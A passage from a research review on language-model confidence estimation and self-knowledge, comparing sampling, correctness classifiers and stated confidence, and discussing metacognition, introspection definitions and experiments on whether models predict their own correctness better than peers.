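Researchers also disagree about whether post-training helps. Tao and colleagues found that it improved all three single-run scores in Qwen3, while Müller and colleagues found that it usually pushed nearly all the probability onto one option and made calibration worse. The conflict may arise because they measured different probabilities. Tao and colleagues averaged over every token in a reply that included some reasoning, while Müller and colleagues used only the letter of the chosen option.

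None of the five comparisons above lists a model released in 2026. Their newest models include gpt-oss, from August 2025. The study by Ghosh and colleagues is recent but used the older Qwen2.5 family. Meyer and colleagues tested self-reported confidence in the newer Claude Sonnet 5, but on only about a hundred TriviaQA questions. Sampling may therefore not keep its lead in the strongest current models, especially since stated confidence has improved with reasoning.

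For trained classifiers, the ranking depends on where the training data came from. The probes of Radharapu and colleagues had the best ECE for all six judges on JudgeBench but were worse than stated confidence for all six on RewardBench, where the judges were right more often. A probe trained on verdicts that were 70% accurate will tend to give estimates around 70%, which is too low when accuracy rises to 90%. A judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated on easy items. The researchers describe the probes' low estimates as an advantage where false confidence is harmful. That may be true, but the low estimates come from the training data, and a probe trained on easy items could be overconfident on hard ones for the same reason.

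### When the answer is a chain of actions

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching, running code and reading the results. A single confidence score is harder to interpret for an agent, because a step can be right while the task fails. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task.

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to finish a task, reports 90% confidence in each, and gets each right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, all ten steps succeed in 35% of runs. If errors always occur together, so that each run is entirely right or entirely wrong, all ten succeed in 90% of runs. Estimating how often the whole task succeeds therefore requires knowing how errors are correlated, as well as the confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were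 linked in the agent runs they studied.

In a test of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' own stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number is probably a strong baseline because an agent still working at step 40 has often run into trouble. Some of the uncertainty also comes from tools and websites that the model can't assess by examining itself.

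Pooling all the steps can hide overconfidence late in a task. Suppose an agent reports a 60% chance of success at both step 5 and step 40, but 80% of the runs at step 5 succeed and only 40% of those at step 40 do. Pooling equal numbers of runs from each step gives a success rate of 60% and an ECE of 0, although the ECE at each step is 0.2. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration at several points in a run. In their data, this revealed late overconfidence that the pooled figure had hidden.

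Sampling is awkward for agents. Ten more attempts at a 50-step task take 500 more steps, and some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be safely repeated. Two runs may also take different routes to the same correct result, so disagreement between their actions doesn't necessarily mean either is wrong.

### What each estimate needs and costs

The table summarizes the choice for ordinary questions with one answer. The sampling row covers both semantic entropy and sampling agreement.

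| Estimate | Access needed | Labels needed | Added cost per question | Typical strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Text; token probabilities for some versions | None, except to turn the score into a probability | About ten more runs, plus comparing the answers | Detects guesses | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Correctness classifier | Hidden states for a probe; text for other types | Often thousands of marked answers | Almost nothing after training | Well calibrated on familiar data; catches some repeated errors | Becomes less reliable on new data |
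| Self-reported confidence | Text; token probabilities for the usual P(True) | None | A few tokens, or one short extra run | Works with nearly any model; often better after reasoning | Stays too high and changes with the prompt |

For 1,000 questions with ten samples each, the model runs 11,000 times, 1,000 to produce the answers shown to users and 10,000 to measure how much the samples vary. Grouping the samples by meaning takes 9 to 45 comparisons per question, or 9,000 to 45,000 in total, though a small model can make these comparisons.

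The cost depends mostly on how much the model writes. The next table assumes an invented price of $10 per million output tokens and ignores the cost of reading prompts and comparing answers. Before any confidence estimate, answering the whole set would cost $0.20 at 20 tokens per answer, or $20 if the model reasons first and writes 2,000 tokens per answer. The probe's training set has 2,000 answers, about as many as Kossen and colleagues used for short answers.

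| Estimate | Extra runs | Extra cost, 20-token answers | Extra cost, 2,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples per question | 10,000 | $2.00 | $200 |
| Stated percentage, five tokens | 0 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Probe, training set (paid once) | 2,000 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Probe, in use | 0 | Close to $0 | Close to $0 |

After 200 questions, the probe has saved as many model runs as its training used, since sampling would have used 2,000 runs by then. Marking the training answers can take far more work than producing them. At one minute each, marking 2,000 answers by hand takes about 33 hours, and some of that must be repeated whenever the model or the kind of question changes.

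## What would count as a model's own assessment of its ability?

A score can detect a language model's errors without being the model's own assessment of its ability. Similarly, a teacher can often predict which exam questions a student will get wrong, whether or not the student could. Psychologists call a person's judgements about their own thinking metacognition. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) found little consensus on how to define metacognition in language models or test for it.

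Five criteria recur in the literature, and a confidence estimate can meet some of them without the others:

- The model produces the judgement itself. Nobody else computes it from the model's answers or hidden states.
- The judgement depends causally on the internal states it is about, so it changes when they change.
- It is specific to the model and doesn't just reflect how hard the question is for models in general.
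- The model makes it without doing the task.
- It guides what the model does next, such as whether it answers or abstains.

The five criteria do not guarantee accuracy, because a model that has learned a misconception could meet all of them and still state high confidence in a wrong answer.

### Monitoring and control

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta level, which tracks how the remembering is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow back down. For example, a student is monitoring when she senses that she hasn't learned a word, and exercising control when she then studies it for longer.

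Monitoring and control can each occur alone. A model might detect that it is likely to fail and answer anyway, or it might refuse all medical questions under a fixed rule, without any monitoring. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted an approach from animal research to test control without asking models for self-reports. He found increasingly strong evidence that leading models released since early 2024 could act on their own confidence, though only coarsely and in some contexts. Reports and actions can also disagree, as when the models tested by Ghosh and colleagues passed on questions for which they had stated high confidence.

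Nelson and Narens treat a person's report as data to explain, not as a description of what is happening in the person's mind. They compare the report to a telescope that an optics researcher studies to find its distortions. In one experiment they describe, researchers very briefly flashed an answer that the participant had failed to recall. Recall rose to 28%, compared with 10% after a nonsense flash, but participants' feeling that they knew the answer didn't change significantly. They were using information that their monitoring had missed. Similarly, in Kumaran's results for Gemma 4, the model seemed to act on information that its stated confidence left out.

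### Judging before trying

People can judge whether they know an answer before they recall it. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which these judgements were faster than recall, so participants can't have been reporting the result of a finished search. People who can't recall an answer may still feel, often correctly, that they would recognize it.

This timing test is hard to apply to language models, because a standard model passes every token through all its layers whether the question is easy or hard. An experimenter can have the model give its confidence before it writes an answer. But the hidden states may already contain part of the answer by the end of the question, so the model's judgement could still draw on an internal attempt to answer.

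### Inference from cues

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argues that people use cues to infer how strong a memory is, rather than sensing its strength directly. Intrinsic cues come from the material, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of learning, such as how often the person has studied the pair. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience, such as how easily the answer comes to mind.

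The accuracy of a judgement made this way depends on its cues. Koriat describes a study by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which people learned related word pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, though they had predicted the opposite. They had given too much weight to the relation between the words and too little to the extra learning.

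If people infer their own ability from cues, it would be unreasonable to require a model to observe its ability directly. Which cues the model uses matters more. An obscure name in a question is an intrinsic cue, which any model reading the question could use. How strongly one answer stands out in a model's hidden states is closer to a mnemonic cue, and it could differ between models. In Koriat's experiments, people shifted from intrinsic to mnemonic cues as they practised. They got better at predicting which items they would recall, but also became more underconfident.

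Researchers test whether a model's report causally depends on an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by injecting representations into models, which could sometimes report on them but usually failed. Kumaran and colleagues showed that altering one of Gemma's hidden states changed its confidence rating. This establishes a causal link, but the hidden state could still encode how hard the question is rather than the model's own ability to answer it.

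### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) compared three ways of predicting how 168 undergraduates would do on general-knowledge questions that each had already failed to answer. The students ranked these questions by how likely they were to recognize the answer, and then took another test on them. The last column converts each predictor's correlation into the share of question pairs with different outcomes that it ordered correctly. Chance is 50%.

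| Predictor | Mean correlation with the student's results | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who could recall the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Average feeling of knowing among other people | 0.12 | 56% |

The students' own feelings of knowing predicted their results better than other people's did, so the students had some information specific to themselves. But the number of people who knew each answer predicted the results better than either. Nelson and Narens also report a study of well-learned items in which the correlation between feeling of knowing and later recognition fell from 0.28 to 0.01 after the researcher controlled for item difficulty, so nearly all the accuracy in that study came from knowing which items were hard.

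*The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993) compared people with human outsiders instead. Its 106 participants predicted their own recognition better than observers who had watched them try to recall the answers, and the observers did better than judges who knew almost nothing about the participants. The judges had to guess how hard each question was, whereas the 1986 study had measured it. So whether people seem to have special knowledge of themselves depends on how well informed the outsider is, and the same applies to any test of a language model.

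### Separating accuracy from self-knowledge

A model's accuracy affects how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options. Half the guesses are right by luck, and the person has no way of knowing which ones. They therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong, from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what the person's performance allows.

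Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d' that makes this comparison possible. It builds on d', a standard measure of performance when there are two options. Suppose a model has to mark statements as true or false. The theory assumes that each statement produces some amount of internal evidence that it is true. This amount varies along one bell curve for true statements and another for false ones, and d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

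d' = z(share of true statements marked true) − z(share of false statements marked true)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model that marks 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones as true has a d' of about 2.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and would be more confident the further that evidence was from the cut-off between "true" and "false". For any d', this determines how often wrong answers get high confidence, given how often right answers do. Meta-d' is the d' at which an ideal observer would have produced the confidence ratings in the data. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives the efficiency.

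The three models in this table are invented. Each rates its confidence as high or low after marking a set of statements, half of them true.

| Model | Accuracy | d' | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | AUROC | meta-d' | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 2 | 59% | 14% | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 84% | 2 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 69% | 1 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |

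Models B and C have the same AUROC, but C's confidence is as good as its evidence allows, while B loses half of its evidence when it rates its answers. Models A and C are equally efficient, and A has the higher AUROC only because it is better at the task. A difference in AUROC between a strong model and a weak one can therefore reflect a difference in accuracy rather than in self-knowledge.

Meta-d' doesn't solve the problem of difficulty, however. Fleming and Lau assume all the items are about equally hard, which is far from true of a trivia dataset. Suppose a model gets 95% of 500 easy statements right and 55% of 500 hard ones, and states high confidence for every easy statement and low confidence for every hard one. Within each group, its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Over all 1,000 statements, though, 63% of its right answers and only 10% of its wrong ones have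 high confidence. Its meta-d' is about 2.45 and its d' is 1.35, which gives an apparent efficiency of 1.8, even though anyone who could tell the easy statements from the hard ones could have supplied the same ratings.

Efficiency can also exceed 1 when the rating draws on more information than the answer did. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* gives the example of a person answering under time pressure. A model that answers at once and then reasons before rating its answer would be in a similar position. Meta-d' also requires two fixed options, so it doesn't apply directly to open questions.

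### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about whether a model's report counts as introspective only if it draws on better access to the model's internal states than an outsider has. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, say that such access isn't required. They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their definition follows accounts of human introspection in which people infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's.

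Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, and they conclude that it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. In the second, they told an earlier Gemini model that it had a sampling temperature and asked whether the temperature was high or low. When the temperature was low, the model answered correctly, citing the consistency of its recent replies. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the report.

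Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a feverish person's temperature while they sleep and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues instead require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

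They then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being told to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, a model judged its own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

These results weaken the temperature example, but they don't show which definition is better. A report that is right only by chance isn't accurate, so it fails Comșa and Shanahan's test as well. The thermometer argument is the better case for the stricter definition. A causal link alone doesn't show that confidence is about one particular model, because an obscure name in a question could causally lower every model's confidence.

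The stricter definition also has problems. Unless a table of how many people knew each answer counts as special knowledge, students in the 1986 study would arguably fail the definition, because the table predicted their results better than they did. It is similarly unclear whether the marked answers used to train a probe count as special knowledge. If they don't, a model's report would have to be more reliable than the probe to qualify, because a trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Sampling ten answers takes much more compute than a short report, so a report that was only as reliable as sampling could still qualify.

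Nelson and colleagues distinguished two meanings of privileged access: having information that other people happen not to have, and having information that they cannot have. The second hardly applies to an open model, because anyone can copy its hidden states in full. It is therefore reasonable to define a model's privileged access by how reliable it is and how much computation it takes, as Song and colleagues do. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that researchers often treat privileged access as a prerequisite for introspection but still disagree about whether language models have it.

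A third definition, by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, differs from the other two in requiring that the system can use the information to control its behaviour as it goes along.

### What each estimate could show

The table applies the five criteria to the three kinds of estimate. "Possibly" means that a suitable experiment could find the criterion met.

| Criterion | Semantic entropy | Correctness classifier | Self-reported confidence |
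|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces it | No | No | Yes |
| It depends on the model's internal states | Indirectly, through the answers | Yes for a probe; no for a text classifier | Possibly |
| It is specific to the model | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| It needs no attempt at the task | No | Yes, if it reads only the question | Yes, if the model gives it before answering or reasoning |
| It guides what the model does | No | No | Possibly |

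Semantic entropy measures a model's behaviour when it attempts the task. A person who gave ten different answers to the same question on ten different days evidently wouldn't know the answer, but they might feel sure every time. Entropy can likewise show that a model is guessing without showing that it has any estimate of its chances of being right. A model could base a report on its own samples, as in Cao and colleagues' hybrid method. That report might satisfy the causal definition of introspection, but another model could read the same samples.

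A classifier's output is another system's prediction. Even a probe, which reads the model's own hidden states, can't show that the model uses the information in them. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) similarly argues that entropy and external classifiers improve on self-reports but don't show whether a model's confidence reflects an assessment of its own particular abilities.

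Self-reported confidence is the only one of the three estimates that the model itself makes, so only it could meet all five criteria. But a model could state the same number without assessing its own ability, by imitating how confident people sound or recognizing a hard question. Training makes the distinction even less clear, because a model that has learned from graded answers what confidence to state, like Cacioli's version of Gemma, gives a report that is also much like a classifier's prediction.

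## Does a model predict its own correctness better than another model does?

If a model has information about its own correctness that outside observers lack, which researchers call privileged knowledge, a predictor built on that model should be more accurate than one built on another model. To test this, researchers grade a target model's answers to many questions and train two predictors on those grades, one starting from the target model and one from a second model. Because both predictors learn from the same grades, any advantage the first has must come from the model it was built on.

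That difference could arise only because the target is a better model to build predictors on, so researchers run the test in both directions. A model that is better in general should predict correctness more accurately for both models' answers, while privileged knowledge should help each model mainly with its own.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported an early version of this test, using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. Each learned to predict from a TriviaQA question the probability that it would answer correctly, called P(IK). Each model's average P(IK) was higher than the other's on the questions that only it got right. The averages were 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B on the 650 questions that only A got right, and 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A on the 826 that only B got right.

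Each model had been trained on its own record, so it may have learned only which subjects it was good at. To test this, the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. Both models predicted A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's correctness, B had an AUROC of 0.872 and A had 0.846. B's advantage on its own answers suggests some privileged knowledge, but A had no such advantage.

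### Two large models predict each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on about 10,000 graded MMLU answers and tested them on about 3,500 others. Each model learned to predict its own correctness and the other's, from either the question alone or the question and the full answer being judged. The table gives accuracy and AUROC.

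| Predictor | Llama's correctness, answer hidden | Qwen's correctness, answer hidden | Llama's correctness, answer shown | Qwen's correctness, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6%, 0.747 | 82.8%, 0.732 | 80.7%, 0.788 | 84.4%, 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2%, 0.753 | 83.1%, 0.763 | 84.4%, 0.875 | 84.6%, 0.838 |

With the answer hidden, the two models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well, at 77.6% and 78.2%. With the answer shown, Qwen did better on both targets. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it check another model's answers. Their tests of Gemma 3 models fit this explanation. When both models were shown the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, that model predicted whether they were correct with 68.7% accuracy, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so with 83.1% accuracy.

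They conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness. The prediction accuracies are weak evidence for this when the answer is hidden. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting "right" would have been as accurate as either model's predictions.

The AUROCs are consistent with models having a small advantage in predicting their own correctness. With the answer hidden, Qwen led Llama by 0.031 on Qwen's correctness and by 0.006 on Llama's. In a smaller pair, Llama3.1-8B led Qwen2.5-7B by 0.025 on its own correctness and by 0.007 on Qwen's. Qwen3-8B led Qwen2.5-7B by 0.042 on its own correctness and by 0.032 on Qwen2.5-7B's. In all three pairs, the better predictor's lead was larger on its own correctness, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise with this many questions.

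When the answer was shown, the pattern reversed, and Qwen2.5-72B's lead over Llama was smaller on its own answers (0.054) than on Llama's (0.087). This fits the tendency of models to rate their own mistakes as plausible.

### One classifier for many models

If a classifier doesn't need to be built on the model whose answers it judges, one classifier could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, giving it the model's name, the question and the answer each time. The table shows how well this and other methods predicted whether Llama3.1-8B answered MMLU questions correctly.

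| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.807 | 0.219 |
| Stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on Llama3.1-8B's record | 0.857 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.023 |

The stated confidence in this comparison appears to be Qwen3-8B's rating of Llama's answers, not Llama's rating of its own. A more direct comparison with self-report used Llama3-70B. Its own P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.849 for the shared classifier.

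The shared classifier predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own marked answers (0.867 against 0.835). The shared classifier had eight times as many marked answers to train on, and most of what it learned seems to concern questions and answers rather than particular models. In a version that saw only the option the target model had chosen, removing the target's name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The full classifier also worked on Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a classifier trained on Phi-3-mini's own marked answers.

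The classifier transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. On TriviaQA, the classifier trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Rescaling its scores with marked answers from 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the ECE to 0.031. Training on both datasets improved AUROC on each, but gave slightly worse calibration on TriviaQA than training on TriviaQA alone.

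These results show that a good correctness classifier doesn't need access to the target model. They don't rule out that a model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness, because a classifier given the answer and more data could make up for lacking that knowledge.

### How agreement between models hides a self-advantage

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden states hold privileged knowledge about its own correctness. They used three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each target model, they trained a self-probe on its own hidden states, peer-probes on the other two models' hidden states, and another probe on an embedding model. All the probes read the last token of the question, before any answer, and were trained on the same correctness labels.

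Three of the five datasets test factual recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA without its supporting paragraphs), and two contain maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). On the full test sets, outside probes did about as well as self-probes in maths for all three models and in factual recall for two of them. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than outside probes on factual recall. However, Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so its advantage may come from generally better representations of the questions.

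Ashuach and colleagues argue that a test on all questions can hide privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail together. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. For example, if two models each answer half of 100 questions correctly and have the same result on 80, a perfect predictor of one model's correctness would also be right about the other model on those 80 questions.

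| | Peer right | Peer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 40 | 10 |
| Target wrong | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a probe perfectly predicted when the peer would be right but had no other information about the target. It would still predict the target's result correctly on 80 questions, and its AUROC for the target would be 0.80.

A realistic probe is less accurate. If its AUROC for the peer's correctness is 0.75, its AUROC for the target's is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.65, using Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula for marking errors with 20% of the marks flipped. The peer-probe can also use signs of the question's difficulty, so it may match the self-probe even if the target has privileged knowledge.

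### Questions on which models disagree

To remove this help, Ashuach and colleagues compared probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the example, these are the 20 questions in the two smaller cells. On these questions, the target fails whenever the peer succeeds, so a probe that only predicted the peer's success, as a stand-in for the target's, would drop from an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.25.

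They trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreement subset only for testing. If they had retrained the probes on the subset, a peer-probe could have done well without any information from inside the target, by learning to detect when the peer would succeed and predicting the opposite for the target.

On the factual subsets, self-probes beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with both linear probes and small neural networks. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, which seems to mean that the self-probe closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When they added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside source, the self-probes of the three original models still led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and seven of the nine leads were statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's self-probe had a statistically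 significant lead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka.

These leads are small, and the self-probes perform poorly on the factual disagreement subsets. The reported differences and percentages imply that the three original models' self-probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 there, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. Most of what a self-probe detects on factual questions therefore seems to be common to several models. When two models disagree on a factual question, a self-probe would be little help in deciding which one to believe.

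Marking errors may explain some of the low scores. The researchers marked a factual answer as right if it contained an accepted alias. If this rule mismarked 3% of each model's answers, independently, about a quarter of the apparent disagreements would be false.

In maths, outside probes matched or beat self-probes even on the disagreement subset. The evidence from GSM1K is limited because each pair of the original models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, compared with at least 2,500 for MATH. The figures from the check with Qwen3-32B imply that Gemma's self-probe and the best outside probe both had AUROCs of roughly 0.66 on the MATH disagreements. Gemma's strengths in maths therefore differed from those of its peers, but an outside probe could learn them from which of Gemma's answers were marked correct.

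### Where the advantage appears in the network

The layer results support the explanation that the self-probe's advantage comes from memory. On factual questions, the self-probe had no advantage in the early layers, but it gained a reliable lead about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and that lead grew towards the end. Early layers mostly encode the wording of a question, which is the same for every model, while later layers reflect what a particular model has retrieved about it. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero in all layers, and on GSM1K, outside probes led in most layers.

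This fits a difference between the two kinds of task. Whether a model has stored a given fact depends on its training, while the number of steps in a maths problem is visible to any model. But even on factual questions, much of the probes' performance came from the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only the names and nouns from each question, probes retained 54% to 75% of their performance above chance.

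### Could the subset itself create the advantage?

Questions on which models disagree tend to be near the limit of what each model can do. Hidden states for these questions might differ from those for ordinary questions in a way that favors self-probes, even if the model has no privileged knowledge of its own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues reply that such a shift should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, but the outside probes' performance fell more.

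This reply is incomplete, because the subset would hurt peer-probes more anyway. To the extent that they rely on the peer's chances of success, they favor the wrong prediction on every question in the subset. A peer-probe could therefore score below 0.5, and the self-probe would lead even if it were only guessing. But this could happen only if the peer's hidden states contained information about the peer's own success that the question alone does not reveal. The lead would then still be evidence of privileged knowledge, but in the peer rather than the target. The experiment is therefore better evidence that privileged knowledge exists than of how much each model has.

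A self-probe may also detect a model's judgment of an answer instead of whether the answer is right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two using cases in which a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. Probe directions learned from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. This shows that a model-specific signal can reflect the model's own errors in judging answers. The result doesn't carry over directly to probes that use only the question, because Lu studied hidden states for whole responses.

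### Models predicting their own behaviour

Evidence for privileged access is stronger when a model predicts what it will do than when it predicts whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

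The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained other models on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

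In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorized facts about itself. The researchers suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked to predict.

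This explanation also fits the failures. Models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, probably because such outputs are too long to simulate in one step. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

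Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of a decision helps others predict its later decisions. For example, a model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain why. A second model then predicts the first model's judgement of a patient who differs in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%.

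The team then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Across five families of models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the models' own explanations scored 30% to 36% and the substitutes 28% to 33%. Within each family, the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. Models that reason before answering may have drawn on that reasoning in their explanations, and the other model couldn't see it. The Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first, had the smallest lead.

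Even that advantage doesn't require a model to have access to how it reached its decision. A model that gives a lot of weight to age will tend to mention age in its explanation and to change its answer when the age changes. The explanation would then help predict the model's answers because the weight on age affects both.

A newer experiment found that models had no advantage over other models in predicting their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from realistic conversations and tested which edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

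Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, using 23,944 examples for each target. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. They note that Li and colleagues (2026) found a self-advantage with the same two models in a narrower test involving planted hints. They are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need more training on varied behaviours before a self-advantage appears.

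### Why correctness is a different target

A model's behaviour depends on the model itself, so a model that can simulate its own output has all the information it needs to predict what it will do. Another model cannot do better by knowing more about the world. Whether the answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model. A model that would confidently name Sydney as Australia's capital can predict that answer but not that it is wrong, while one that knows the capital is Canberra can predict the error more easily. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a model has no direct access to the truth about a question.

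Models are also more alike in which questions they answer correctly than in many of the behaviours tested in *Looking Inward*. Those behaviours, such as which animal to add to a list, had no right answer, so models had little reason to make the same choice. On factual questions, models tend to give the same answers because there is a right one, and shared gaps in their training data cause them to fail on the same questions. Another model can therefore predict a model's correctness much more easily than its choice of animal.

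A model could still use its behaviour as a clue to its correctness. If it predicted that its answers to a question would vary in meaning, it could infer that it was probably guessing. Semantic entropy uses the variation among real samples in the same way. This clue would give the model an advantage over its peers to the extent that its answers vary on questions they answer consistently. Ashuach and colleagues found a self-advantage on factual recall, where such differences between models are most likely. But the clue would fail whenever the model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

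## Does stated confidence reflect what one particular model can do?

Ashuach and colleagues found the small self-advantage on factual questions in models' hidden states. Moran and Whiting looked for a similar advantage in stated confidence in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, question by question and without attempting the task, what it in particular can do. A model that only recognizes hard questions lacks this ability, however well calibrated its confidence is.

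The researchers asked 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers 4,921 questions from six benchmarks. SQuAD, MMLU-Pro and LegalBench mainly test recall and finding information in text. MathBench, OmniMath and SciCode test maths and scientific programming. For each question, the researchers held back some help, such as SQuAD's Wikipedia passage, MMLU-Pro's answer options or a worked solution without its final answer.

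Each model made two kinds of yes/no judgement, with a brief explanation. Before attempting a question, it judged whether it could answer correctly without the help. After answering a question correctly with the help, it judged whether it could have done so without it. On LegalBench, models made only the first kind of judgement.

### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting used the tetrachoric correlation, a measure for yes/no data, to see how far the models agreed about which questions they could answer. It assumes that each model has a hidden level of confidence for each question and answers yes when that level passes a threshold. Each model's share of yes answers determines its threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden levels that would produce the observed share of questions on which both answer yes.

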